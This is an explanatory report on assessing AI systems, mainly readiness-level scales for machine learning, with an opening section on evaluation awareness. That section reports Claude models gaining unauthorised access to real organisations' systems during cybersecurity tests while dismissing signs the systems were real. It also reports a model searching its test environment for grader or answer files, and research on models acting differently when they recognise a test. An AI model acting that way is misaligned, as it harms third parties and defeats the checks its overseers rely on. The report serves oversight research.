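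| Sign of awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

Many tests were easy to spot because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file with a name such as "solution.py". The separate copy judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same share as for real ones. The simulated conversations were also within a factor of 2.6 of real use on the other two measures.

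These are strong results for the simulation, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might recognise the test from the change of style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show in *EvalDetectBench* that traces of the original model can persist. When they asked models to judge how test-like conversations looked, the judgements depended partly on which company's model had written the conversations. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages did not remove this effect.

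Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The AUROC (the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation) was between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best. The problem is therefore likely to grow if developers keep using the same kinds of test.

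A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that detecting a test and acting differently in it were only weakly related. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models all distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal calculations, but this may have no effect on their answers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that searched its test environment for files that might contain the grader or the expected answers. The model found nothing useful, and another model that hardly mentioned grading did better on the same tasks.

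The opposing evidence comes mainly from experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, and a study of reasoning models in which statements about being tested had little effect on behaviour. These findings show that a model can hide bad behaviour from a test, but not that current models often do.

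This uncertainty can make a test unusable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also reports that an outside evaluator refused to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The refusal was reasonable because the evaluator couldn't tell whether good results reflected the model's usual behaviour.

### Simulated tests connected to real systems

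A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which is the usual worry, or worse, because actions in a simulation appear to have no consequences. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the exercises were simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environments.

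When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what they believed. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away clear signs that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the test from the most serious case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

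Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercises. It thinks the models are unlikely to behave this badly in ordinary use, where nobody is asking them to carry out an attack and safeguards that Anthropic switched off for the tests would be active. Even so, its checks before release had given no warning that they could. None of the cybersecurity exercises in those checks had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that could not be solved within the limits set.

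Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the most serious incident. In this copy, the model from the incident took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In the original incident, the model wrongly dismissed evidence that the systems were real. A simulated copy can't fully reproduce that mistake, so Anthropic is cautious about using the lower figure to predict how the newer models would behave on real systems.

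The incidents also show that test records need checking. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. It found that incident in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. Tests on live systems give better evidence about real behaviour, but a model that behaves badly in them can do real harm. METR is now investigating the four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to test records from outside the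 period in which the incidents occurred.

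## Technology readiness levels for machine learning

GPT-4o's flattery and the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars both came with updates to systems already in service. A readiness scale for machine learning therefore needs rules for changes to released systems. Lavin and Renard (2020) proposed such a scale in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, drawing on their experience in spacecraft engineering and machine learning. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) expanded it in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They consider NASA's process overkill for most machine learning and describe theirs as lean.

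### The ten levels

The scale sets out what developers have to produce, and who has to approve it, before a technology moves up a level.

| Level | Name | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Stated hypotheses, sound mathematics and a review of earlier work |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or artificial data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results in a simulated setting or on benchmarks, and a formal list of requirements |
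| 3 | System development | Well-organised, tested prototype code, with version control for models and data |
| 4 | Proof of concept | A demonstration on real data from a possible use, with measures that matter to users |
| 5 | Capability | Proof that the research requirements are met, and a draft of the product requirements |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code, and checks on data from different sources |
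| 7 | Integration | Tests of critical scenarios and of data quality inside the larger system |
| 8 | Mission-ready | Validation of every requirement, and trials under expected conditions |
| 9 | Deployment | Continuous monitoring and regular reviews |

The evidence changes most at level 4. Until then, a team can use public benchmarks, a convenient sample or artificial data, but level 4 requires real data from the intended use. Level 6 adds data from other sources, which is roughly the check that exposed weaknesses in the Air Force's target recognition software.

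Like NASA's scale, the machine learning scale sets no maximum failure rate. The team writes its own requirements, and reviewers judge the results against them. This is one reason later scales add separate criteria for trust and governance.

The level numbers also don't match other scales. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a proposal for rating AI projects automatically, equates level 4 on this scale with level 5 on the European Commission's. Anyone who quotes a level for an AI system should therefore name the scale.

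### Reviews, cards and switchbacks

Each level ends with a gated review, in which a panel either passes the technology or lists the remaining work. At level 0 the panel is just the head of the research team. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Every review includes an ethics checklist. The scale doesn't require reviewers from outside the organisation, whereas the experts in a US defence assessment usually come from outside the programme office.

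The reviewers also see a risk score for each requirement, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value, rated from 1 to 10. A component with a 1% chance of failure and a value of 10 scores 0.1, the same as one with a 10% chance and a value of 1. The score can help a team decide what to test first. But because values stop at 10, a fatal failure can count for at most ten times as much as an equally likely trivial one.

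A TRL card is a status report that stays with a component as it moves through the levels. It names the people responsible, the current level and the versions of the code, model and data. It also records what usually only the developers know, such as their assumptions and the cases where the model performs badly.

Lavin and colleagues give a sample card for level 4 software that helps pathologists examine brain tissue. It reports an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also states that the images must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, and that a new image source would require retraining the full model. A hospital with a different scanner would know that the 97% doesn't apply to it. The card lists "S. Wozniak" and "S. Jobs" as the product's owner and reviewer, so at least some of its entries are placeholders.

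A switchback sends a component back to an earlier level, where it has to meet the requirements and pass the reviews again. There are three kinds:

- A discovery switchback follows when developers find a technical gap. For example, a component at level 4 may need more basic research at level 2.
- A review switchback is a panel's decision, often made because priorities or funding have changed.
- An embedded switchback is part of the process from the start. The most important one for safety applies after release: any change to a component of the deployed version sends it back to level 7 or earlier.

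The embedded switchback resembles NASA's practice of lowering the readiness level of proven equipment in a new setting, but a software change is enough to trigger the switchback. This rule would have required Waymo to repeat integration tests for its August 2025 release. Those tests would have caught the fault only if they included a car waiting behind a stopped school bus.

Teams that use existing technology can start above level 0, but they can't skip levels after that. The starting level is a matter of judgement. Lavin and Renard would start an off-the-shelf object recognition model at level 4, while the 2021 version of the scale suggests level 3. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version, adds that a team shouldn't send work back to a level it never worked at, because it may lack the skills that level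 requires.

### The weakest-part rule

A system's level is the lowest level of any of its parts. If a model is at level 8, its data pipeline at level 6 and its user interface at level 9, the system is at level 6. Averaging would give 7.7 and hide the data pipeline's low level. The rule also avoids the main objection to the System Readiness Level, because it uses only the order of the levels.

A system can be no more ready than its least ready component, but it may be less ready, because two components can each be at level 9 without ever having run together. Lavin and colleagues describe a phone app that uses several models and the user's input to sort rubbish for recycling. A slight loss of accuracy in the first model may have little effect on the later steps until an unusual photograph makes the whole app fail. A changed component therefore has to go back to level 7, where engineers test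 it inside the larger system.

### A meteor detector from level 1 to level 9

One example in the 2021 paper is a NASA project that has used hundreds of ordinary security cameras to watch the night sky for meteors since 2010. Scientists originally collected the hard disks and decided by hand which streaks of light were meteors. In 2017, a research team began automating this work.

At level 1 the team studied what else appears in the pictures, including satellites, aircraft lights and the eyes of cats peering into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole pipeline, from video to answer, and then improved the parts. At level 4 it trained models on difficult real data. Reviewers from several fields helped the team notice and correct an imbalance in the data. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have missed it without these reviewers.

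At level 5 the team built a website where the public could see the previous night's meteors and check the model's answers. The public's feedback led to a better training method at level 6. At level 7 the team had to connect the model to older software from partner organisations. At level 8 it tried a technique that used a decade of unlabelled video, which raised the scores slightly. The team sent the technique back to level 7 for a later version and released the rest of the system.

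At level 9 the team watches for changes in weather, smoke and cloud. Cameras in Australia and New Zealand introduced a new problem, because the model can misclassify fireflies and other insects there as meteors.

The compulsory switchback for changed components does not apply when fireflies at a new camera site cause false alarms, because the inputs have changed but the model has not. Monitoring has to reveal the false alarms first, and reviewers may then recommend a switchback. Once the team retrains the model to ignore fireflies, the changed model has to return to at least level 7. A new use, such as tracking falling satellite debris, would send it back further, to level 4, because the team would need a demonstration on real data for that purpose.

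The project has since grown sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers. Its automation began three years before Lavin and Renard published their scale, so the account of its progress through the levels may have been partly reconstructed afterward.

### What the scale requires after release

Level 9 of NASA's scale rests on a record of successful operation. Level 9 of the machine learning scale also requires a team to keep checking that its evidence still applies. The team has to monitor three things:

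- Data quality can suffer if, for example, a supplier changes a file format without warning.
- Data drift is distribution shift that develops after release, for example when a hospital starts to admit older patients.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. A new treatment might mean that patients with a certain blood result no longer become seriously ill.

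Input records can reveal data drift immediately, but the team can usually detect concept drift only after learning the correct answers. Those answers may arrive late, as with sepsis, so the scale requires the team to store the model's outputs and later compare them with the outcomes. The team must also log the data itself, and users need a direct way to report problems to the researchers.

Developers write the drift tests well before release. At level 7 they choose a "golden dataset", a fixed set of test cases for comparing each new version with the last. At level 8 they can run the model in shadow mode, in which it processes live data but nobody acts on its answers. After release, owners and other stakeholders review the system regularly, which helps with slow changes that set off no alarm.

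These requirements are sensible and directly address changes in the system and its inputs, but they do less about changes in how people work. If a nurse stops reading alerts, that doesn't show up in the model's inputs or accuracy, so a team would notice only if it also recorded what users do with the output.

### Readiness and generality

A readiness level also depends on how broadly someone defines the technology. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *AI Watch*, a study for the European Commission, with charts that plot readiness against generality. The vertical axis is the ordinary nine-level scale, and the horizontal axis runs from a narrow version of a technology to more general ones, each able to do everything the previous one can.

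A robot vacuum cleaner that only cleans floors is at readiness level 9, and many homes have one. A robot that also picks up objects, puts them back and cleans shelves while people and pets move around is at a much lower level. Most of the charts in the study show the same fall in readiness as the range of tasks widens.

| Technology | Narrowest version | Readiness | Most general version | Readiness |
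|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Fixed knowledge of one field | 9 | Broad knowledge and common sense | 1 |
| Speech recognition | A few voice commands | 9 | Native-level understanding in any conditions | 1 to 3 |
| Facial recognition | Comparing a cooperative person with one photo | 9 | Identifying anyone, even in a medical mask | 1 to 4 |
| Virtual assistants | Set written questions on one subject | 9 | Open-ended conversation that anticipates needs | 1 to 3 |

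These ratings describe the field at the start of the decade, and several are out of date. For example, chatbots now hold open-ended conversations with hundreds of millions of people. A rating still needs a stated scope, and it also needs a date.

The scope has to include the people affected. The study puts facial recognition in controlled settings, such as the entrance to a workplace, at level 9. It puts a more general version, which would be equally accurate across age, sex and race, at level 3 to 5. US government tests had found that false match rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between racial groups. A product could therefore be "proven in operation" and still be unreliable for many of the people it is used on.

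The charts also have weaknesses as measurements. Each point represents the best system anywhere, so it can't be used to judge the particular product a hospital or police force has bought. The researchers acknowledge that the slope depends on how finely they divide the horizontal axis. They describe their expert panel as independent, but one author sat on it, and most of its members worked at the same two institutions as most of the authors.

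Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn that funding programmes often ask for a particular readiness level, which tempts researchers to solve a narrow version of a problem and choose a test where their method works. The resulting product may reach level 9 but have no use beyond that narrow problem.

### General-purpose models

A single readiness level is least informative for a general-purpose model. Suppose a hospital uses one language model to draft letters, summarise records and suggest drug doses. Letter drafting might be at level 9, summarising in a pilot at level 7 and dose suggestion at level 4. Calling the model "level 9" would be accurate only for the letters. Vasquez and colleagues propose that if the evidence covers less than the claim, the rating should be lowered to the level that the evidence supports for the whole claim. For a claim that covers all three uses, that would be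 level 4.

The same applies to companies that build products on another developer's model. Under the rules of Vasquez and colleagues, a product doesn't inherit the readiness of a pretrained model inside it. Lavin and colleagues complain that industry teams usually adjust a pretrained model on some new data and go straight to deployment, which skips levels 5 to 7.

Pooling the test results for many uses can hide how little evidence there is for each one. If a developer tests 200 uses with 300 cases each and finds no failures in the 60,000 trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.005% for that mix of uses. But the bound for any single use is 3/300, or 1%, and this is the bound that applies to a user who asks only about drug doses.

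A new version of a general-purpose model changes every use at once, so each use would have to go back to level 7. A developer can repeat the process for three uses but not for the thousands that the public invents, many of which the developer doesn't know about. The scale assumes that a team can write down what its product is for. A chatbot's developer can do so for the uses it advertises and those where errors are most dangerous, but has to rely on samples of real conversations for the rest.

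### Does using the scale improve outcomes?

There is very little evidence that using the readiness scale helps. Lavin and Renard called their approach "proven", and the 2021 paper calls it "industry-hardened", but the evidence consists of accounts of individual projects, some by people who worked on them. A repeated claim in these accounts is that a team would probably have missed a problem without the scale. This is plausible, since reviewers from other fields do notice problems, but none of the accounts compares the project with a similar one that didn't use the scale. Lavin and Renard suggested measuring how long projects spend at each level and how often they return to an earlier one. The 2021 paper repeats the suggestion but reports no such figures.

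Other researchers use readiness levels for machine learning mostly to grade published studies, and their scales differ. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* (2022) follows a version written for intensive care. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026) places a model tested on past patient records with internal validation at level 4. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* (2026) uses its own adaptation of NASA's scale, in which a test on clinical data is enough for level 5. The same study could therefore get a different level in each review. Reviewers also apply these scales after the work is finished, so this use can't show whether the scales help developers.

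There is also little evidence on whether raters agree. Vasquez and colleagues found no public collection of AI projects with levels assigned by experts. They had a language model rate ten graduate theses under several scales. Its average rating was 4.7 on the original NASA scale and 6.2 on the AI Watch version, where it rated nine of the ten theses higher. On the AI Watch version, it rated one thesis at level 7, a prototype working in its real environment, because the software had reconstructed a single object with a real camera.

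The experiment was small, and a machine did the rating, with no expert ratings for comparison. It suggests that the choice of scale can matter, but it doesn't show which scale is right. It also didn't test Lavin and colleagues' scale separately. That scale relies on internal records that outsiders rarely see, so a customer or regulator would usually have to trust the level the developer reports.

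### Do the gates slow development?

Many software teams release small changes often and learn from the results. One objection to the ten levels is that a formal review at each would slow these teams down, which can leave users with a worse product while they wait for improvements.

Lavin and colleagues reply that the scale works alongside such methods and doesn't replace them. A team can iterate quickly within a level, and switchbacks make returning to an earlier level a normal part of the process. They deliberately keep the early levels light, and at level 1 they accept "quick and dirty" code and discourage full testing. They also say that a simple product may need only part of the process, and compare the scale to a pilot's checklist, which doesn't fly the plane. The meteor project gives them some support, because sending the new technique back did not delay the release.

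This answers the objection that the process is rigid, but it doesn't address how much time the reviews take. If a team updated its model every week and needed three working days each time to repeat the reviews at levels 7 and 8, it would spend 156 working days a year on them. A team retraining a model overnight, as Maven's contractors did for Ukraine, could not wait for the reviews.

Automated tests on a golden dataset would reduce the work involved, and a team could save the full panel for larger changes. Lavin and colleagues leave each organisation free to adapt the process, so most would probably use it this way. However, a team could misjudge which changes are small. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial on their own.

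## Scales that grade assurance separately from maturity

A product can be finished and in wide use while its developer has shown little about its safety. Hundreds of hospitals adopted version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model before its first prominent independent test, in which it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Such a model can still qualify for technology readiness level 9, which sets no maximum failure rate. Several researchers have therefore proposed grading the safety evidence as well. An assurance readiness scale is any staged scale that grades how well people have shown a system to be safe, not only how far they have built it.

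The problem is older than AI. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) gives the example of the US Army's Stinger missile, which entered service at level 9. Its designers had assumed that soldiers would operate it perfectly, but soldiers found its 18 firing steps too complicated, and its chance of destroying a target was 30% lower than the design figure.

### Has anyone adopted such a scale?

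No government or standards body appears to have adopted a scale called "assurance readiness levels". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes the scale with the closest name, four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits of AI companies. A basic audit typically lasts a few weeks and relies mainly on querying the models, while a level 2 audit takes months and includes internal documents and staff interviews. A higher level means that the auditors can be more confident in their conclusion, even if they conclude that the company's safety practices are poor.

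Aviation has long assigned software a level from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could cause several deaths. The level determines how much assurance the software needs, and doesn't measure how much its developers have achieved.

A separate scale for human users has moved further towards adoption. Its nine human readiness levels parallel the technology levels. At level 4, for example, engineers test components in a laboratory, while human factors specialists model the user's task and test parts of it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, the scale became a US national standard in 2021, and Congress has since required DOD and the Federal Aviation Administration to review it. A specialist at a defence contractor has applied it to four Army artillery software programmes.

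A second readiness scale can therefore win official acceptance. But this one grades only whether people can use a system safely and effectively, and the evidence that it helps is mostly opinion. According to See, 26 designers and developers at Sandia considered the idea valuable, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors.

New scales keep appearing. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026), for example, proposes nine levels for prompts, the written instructions people give to language models.

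### Readiness and trust in space

The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness levels come from a group set up in 2019 by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues argue that ordinary readiness levels take a human controller's values and judgement for granted. Once software makes some of the decisions, operators also need grounds for trusting it. Testing is unusually difficult because engineers can't fully reproduce space conditions on the ground, and a collision in orbit could create debris that causes further collisions.

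The scale has two axes with nine levels each. The readiness axis covers four aspects of the software:

- Assurance is the extent to which tests have shown that it performs correctly.
- Context is how well developers have defined its role and tried it in the intended environment.
- Implementation is the maturity of the code.
- Operations is how well the software and its operators work together.

The trust axis records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. It starts with the designer, moves to testers at level 3 and operators at level 5, and ends with the whole community of operators.

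Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both axes with an imaginary company that wants to service satellites. The company uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach a neural network to steer one spacecraft towards another and dock with it.

| Level | Readiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company chooses its method and considers the risks | The design seems reasonable to the designer |
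| 2 | The network docks a spacecraft simulated as a single point | Simulated performance matches the designer's expectations |
| 3 | The simulation adds rotation, and developers compare safety monitors | Testers accept the simulated performance |
| 4 | A detailed simulation includes physical contact, and operators comment on it | Testers accept it in several conditions |
| 5 | The network controls a stand-in vehicle on the ground in real time | Operators accept the ground performance |
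| 6 | The software runs on the real spacecraft's hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs | Operators accept its performance on that hardware |
| 7 | A real satellite in orbit practises with a simulated partner | Operators accept it for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Two real spacecraft dock, and the network asks permission before each phase | Operators accept it from varied starting points and for other tasks |
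| 9 | The system has succeeded in several programmes and remains under monitoring | All operators accept it and ask for it |

The safety monitor is a separate program that can take control if the network is about to break a safety limit. It reduces the harm from a mistake the tests missed, provided the monitor works and the limits are right.

The example's best idea is to increase risk gradually. At level 7 the satellite carries out real manoeuvres, but its partner is simulated, so the two can't collide. NASA has built trust in a similar way. In December 2009 engineers uploaded AEGIS, software that chooses scientific targets, to the Opportunity rover, which had been on Mars for almost six years. The rover had completed its main mission, so the team could accept more risk. AEGIS went into routine use on the Curiosity rover in 2016 and later became part of the Perseverance rover's main mission.

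The scale has several gaps as a measure of assurance. It places assurance on the readiness axis, next to code quality, and has no rule for software whose four aspects are at different levels. Polished code with few tests might be at level 8 for implementation and level 4 for assurance. One assessor might rate the software 4 overall and another might rate it 6.

Level 9 also requires success in several programmes but sets no maximum failure rate. If the network docked 50 times without a collision, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 6% on the chance of a collision per docking. An operator planning hundreds of dockings would need much stronger evidence.

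The trust axis records what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. They report that people tend to start by assuming automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. A visible but harmless mistake could therefore lower the trust level, while a dangerous fault that nobody noticed would leave it unchanged. Comparing the two axes can reveal overconfidence when trust exceeds readiness, but not when both are high and wrong.

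The definitions also need more work. The implementation requirement for level 7 is early prototype code, the same as for level 3, even though level 6 already requires code that meets every flight standard. This is probably a drafting mistake. Hobbs and colleagues call the scale a starting point and ask users to report how well it works.

### Five gates for military AI

The AI Readiness Level takes a stricter approach, in which weak safety evidence can hold back a technically mature system. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) developed it for national security in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. They interviewed defence experts who, according to Vasquez and colleagues, considered ordinary readiness levels ineffective for AI. The interviews explain why Browne, Pike and Bailey wanted a new scale, but can't show that it works better.

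In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) adapted the framework to combat systems. It has five gates, and a system should meet a minimum standard at each before full deployment.

| Gate | Question for the assessor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system pursue its commanders' goals within the law and their orders? | A munition ignores a no-strike zone |
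| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied and hostile conditions support trust in it? | Target recognition works in clear weather but not in fog |
| Governance | Who monitors it, controls updates and can switch it off? | Nobody reassesses a retrained model |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test data cover the mission? | A drone trained on summer images flies in winter |
| Human readiness | Do operators know when to rely on it? | Staff follow every recommendation without checking |

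In their 2024 study, Vasquez and colleagues tried the scale on hypothetical systems and found that they often fell short despite high technology readiness. Some were at technology readiness level 9 but only level 1 on the new scale. Because the researchers invented these systems, the results show how far the two scales can diverge but not how often real systems have the same problem.

The gates can catch problems that a single demonstration would miss. If a vision system was trained mostly on daytime images, for instance, a review of its training data should reveal the gap, and a test at dusk should confirm it. Commanders would then know to limit the system's use or collect more images.

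But the 2025 version sets no numerical thresholds. Browne and Bailey would hold back a system that makes things up in 10% of trials, but they don't specify what rate would be acceptable. Omitting thresholds is partly sensible, since an error matters more in a weapon than in a logistics tool. They also allow an urgently needed system to go ahead with a gate only partly met, as long as the shortfall is documented and there is a plan to address it. In practice, this can let a senior official treat a gate as a warning and override it.

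### Grading by a panel of language models

Vasquez and colleagues proposed RAIL to automate the grading. They call its scale an AI Readiness Level, as Browne and colleagues call theirs, but the two scales measure different things. Level 1 on the RAIL scale is an untested idea, while a finished commercial product could be at level 1 on the Browne scale.

RAIL reads a written description of a project. One language model looks for the most advanced setting in which the developers have shown that the system works, and gives it a level from 1 to 9. Six other models each look for gaps in one area: the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each returns a cap of 9 if it finds no gap, 6 for a moderate one or 4 for a serious one, and must quote the passage that justifies the cap. Ordinary program code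 then takes the lowest figure:

Level = min(*e*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *r*)

The level supported by the evidence is *e*, and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the six caps. In a regulated field such as medicine, *r* is 7 unless the description states that the system has certification or approval. In all other cases, *r* is 9. If a system works in a pilot (*e* = 7) but its developers admit that they may not have the right to use their data (a cap of 4), it gets level 4, because an impressive demonstration can't make up for a serious gap that RAIL has found. A final model then reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

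Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on the same ten theses, from a Mexican research centre, that they used to compare the older scales. The panel's ratings ranged from 3 to 5 and averaged 4.5, while a single model with the same rules averaged 4.7. The two agreed on eight theses, and the panel rated the other two 4 where the single model rated them 5. In one of those two, a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the panel's data-quality model found a sentence that the single model had missed, in which the student admitted that the classes in the real validation data were unbalanced.

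The cap lowered another thesis's rating from level 7 to level 4. Its author had put an image-processing model on a public cloud service, and the first rating model counted this as a working pilot. The researchers thought that was too generous, since a public service isn't a pilot with real users.

A panel rating took about 131 seconds, compared with 22 for the single model. The extra time matters little if the panel finds real gaps, but measuring how often it does would require expert ratings, which the test lacked.

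### Treating missing evidence as neutral

RAIL imposes a cap only if the description contains evidence of a gap. If a thesis doesn't mention data protection, the legal model returns 9, the same as for a project with a thorough legal review.

This rule makes sense for sorting research. A summary of a thesis on tomatoes wouldn't normally discuss data protection, and in early trials a single model tended to report nonexistent gaps when a description didn't mention a topic. If such omissions capped projects at level 4, nearly every project would be at level 4 or below, and the scale would stop distinguishing between them.

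The rule is dangerous for safety decisions because RAIL treats each of the six areas as sound until the developer admits a problem, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe. If two companies have equally unbalanced data, the one that checks and reports it gets level 4, while the one that never checks stays at level 5. Companies whose customers care about the level therefore have a reason not to check for problems.

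If one of the six models in RAIL returns an unreadable answer, the program records no cap. This prevents a software fault from penalising a good project, but it can also hide a serious gap.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach with its four ratings. The lowest is for systems whose assessors didn't get enough access to evaluate them. The next is for systems that assessors could examine but that failed to meet basic industry expectations. A company that hides its records therefore gets a lower rating than one whose records reveal poor practice. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the lowest rating shows only that assessors couldn't check the system, which may be safe.

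RAIL would be more useful for safety decisions if it also reported how many of the six areas the description left out. A hospital would then see "level 7, with three areas not examined" instead of "level 7".

### Grading the Epic Sepsis Model as of 2020

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a good test case for these scales because hospitals were using it widely in 2020 and later studies revealed its weaknesses. The table shows the result of applying RAIL's rules by hand.

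| Item | Evidence in 2020 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of operation | Wide use in hospitals, but no description of monitoring for drift | 8 |
| Specification | A defined target: sepsis, as recorded in billing codes | 9, no gap stated |
| Access to data | More than 400,000 patient encounters | 9 |
| Data quality | No admitted problem | 9, by silence |
| Legality | Not discussed | 9, by silence |
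| Expert knowledge | Not discussed | 9, by silence |
| Algorithm | Tested on real patient data, with good reported accuracy | 9 |
| Certification | None mentioned, in a regulated field | 7 |
| Result | Lowest figure | 7 |

If the scale treated the three areas that nobody had discussed as serious gaps, the result would be 4. That choice alone would determine whether the model was rated as a laboratory prototype or as fit for a hospital pilot.

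Browne and Bailey's five gates give a less favourable result. They were designed for combat systems, so "commanders" here has to mean the doctors who run the hospital.

| Gate | Evidence in 2020 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Epic dated sepsis to when a clinician intervened, but hospitals wanted a warning before that | Not met |
| Justified confidence | Accuracy figures from Epic, and no prominent independent test | Not met |
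| Governance | Each hospital chose its own threshold and oversight | Unclear |
| Data readiness | Many patients, but from only three health systems and at least five years old | Partly met |
| Human readiness | Dependent on each hospital's training and workflow | Varies |

These judgements benefit from hindsight, especially the one on alignment. Epic knew how it had defined sepsis, but a hospital may not have known the definition or seen why it mattered. The result would have been the same without the alignment gate, because a hospital could see in 2020 that it had no independent evidence of the model's accuracy, which was reason enough to withhold full approval.

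RAIL might have slowed the model's spread if hospitals had followed it strictly. Level 7 is for pilots, so a hospital that required level 8 for routine use would have rejected the model. But it would have done so because the model lacked a certificate, and getting one would have raised the model to level 8. Most FDA clearances don't require a prospective test on patients, so the model might have received the certificate without any new evidence that it could warn doctors early.

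The five gates would have directed attention to the right test, in which a hospital runs the model silently and counts only the predictions made before clinicians act. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, 5,000 hospitalisations would include about 330 cases, enough to estimate the share the model catches to within about five percentage points. A large hospital could do this with modest effort, though a small one might need to pool its data with others.

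Neither scale alone would probably have stopped the model from spreading, because hospitals could have bought it whatever its grade. The Army also went ahead with Future Combat Systems when its own readiness ratings were low. A rule barring hospitals from showing staff the model's alerts until the model passed an independent test might have worked, and that rule wouldn't require a scale.

### Do raters agree?

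A scale is of little use for comparing products if two careful assessors give the same product different grades. No study appears to have measured how well human raters agree on any of these three scales. With the sepsis model, for example, one assessor could treat Epic's definition of sepsis as an alignment failure, as in the table, while another who saw the same weakness could call it a data problem and pass the model on alignment.

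There is little evidence on automated grading. Vasquez and colleagues cite a study in which a language model assigned ordinary technology readiness levels to eight real prototypes. The model matched the experts exactly on four and came within one level on three more. With so few prototypes, the true rate of exact agreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The study compared the model with experts, so it doesn't show how often experts agree with each other.

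The ratings from RAIL and the single model never differed by more than one level, but most of the theses were similarly mature. Giving every thesis level 5 would have matched RAIL on six of the ten and come within one level on nine. A more demanding test would include ideas, pilots and products in long use, and have several experts grade each one independently.

### Who assigns the level, and can it fall?

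Browne and Bailey want an independent team to do the grading, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own systems, as the Army was about some of its radios. The space scale doesn't name an assessor, so a company could grade itself.

Under RAIL, developers no longer make the judgement, but they still write the description being judged. A company could leave out an unfavourable test result, and even eight unbiased language models could not detect the omission. Independent grading adds little assurance if the developer controls all the evidence. An auditor with access to internal records can look for what the description omits.

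The scales also handle updates differently. Browne and Bailey note that a system can become "un-ready" when its developers retrain it or its performance drifts, and they want monitoring to trigger a new assessment. RAIL grades a reworked system only if somebody submits a new description. It then bases the grade on the current state of the changed part, much like the switchback rule for machine learning. The space scale requires monitoring at level 9 but has no rule for lowering a system's level, even if that monitoring finds a serious fault.

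An old grade can remain in a sales brochure long after the evidence behind it has degraded. An expiry date would help, as would attaching each grade to a particular software version, so that each new version would have no grade until somebody assessed it. But with version-specific grades, a product that changes every week would need constant reassessment or go long periods without a valid grade.

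### What a single number leaves out

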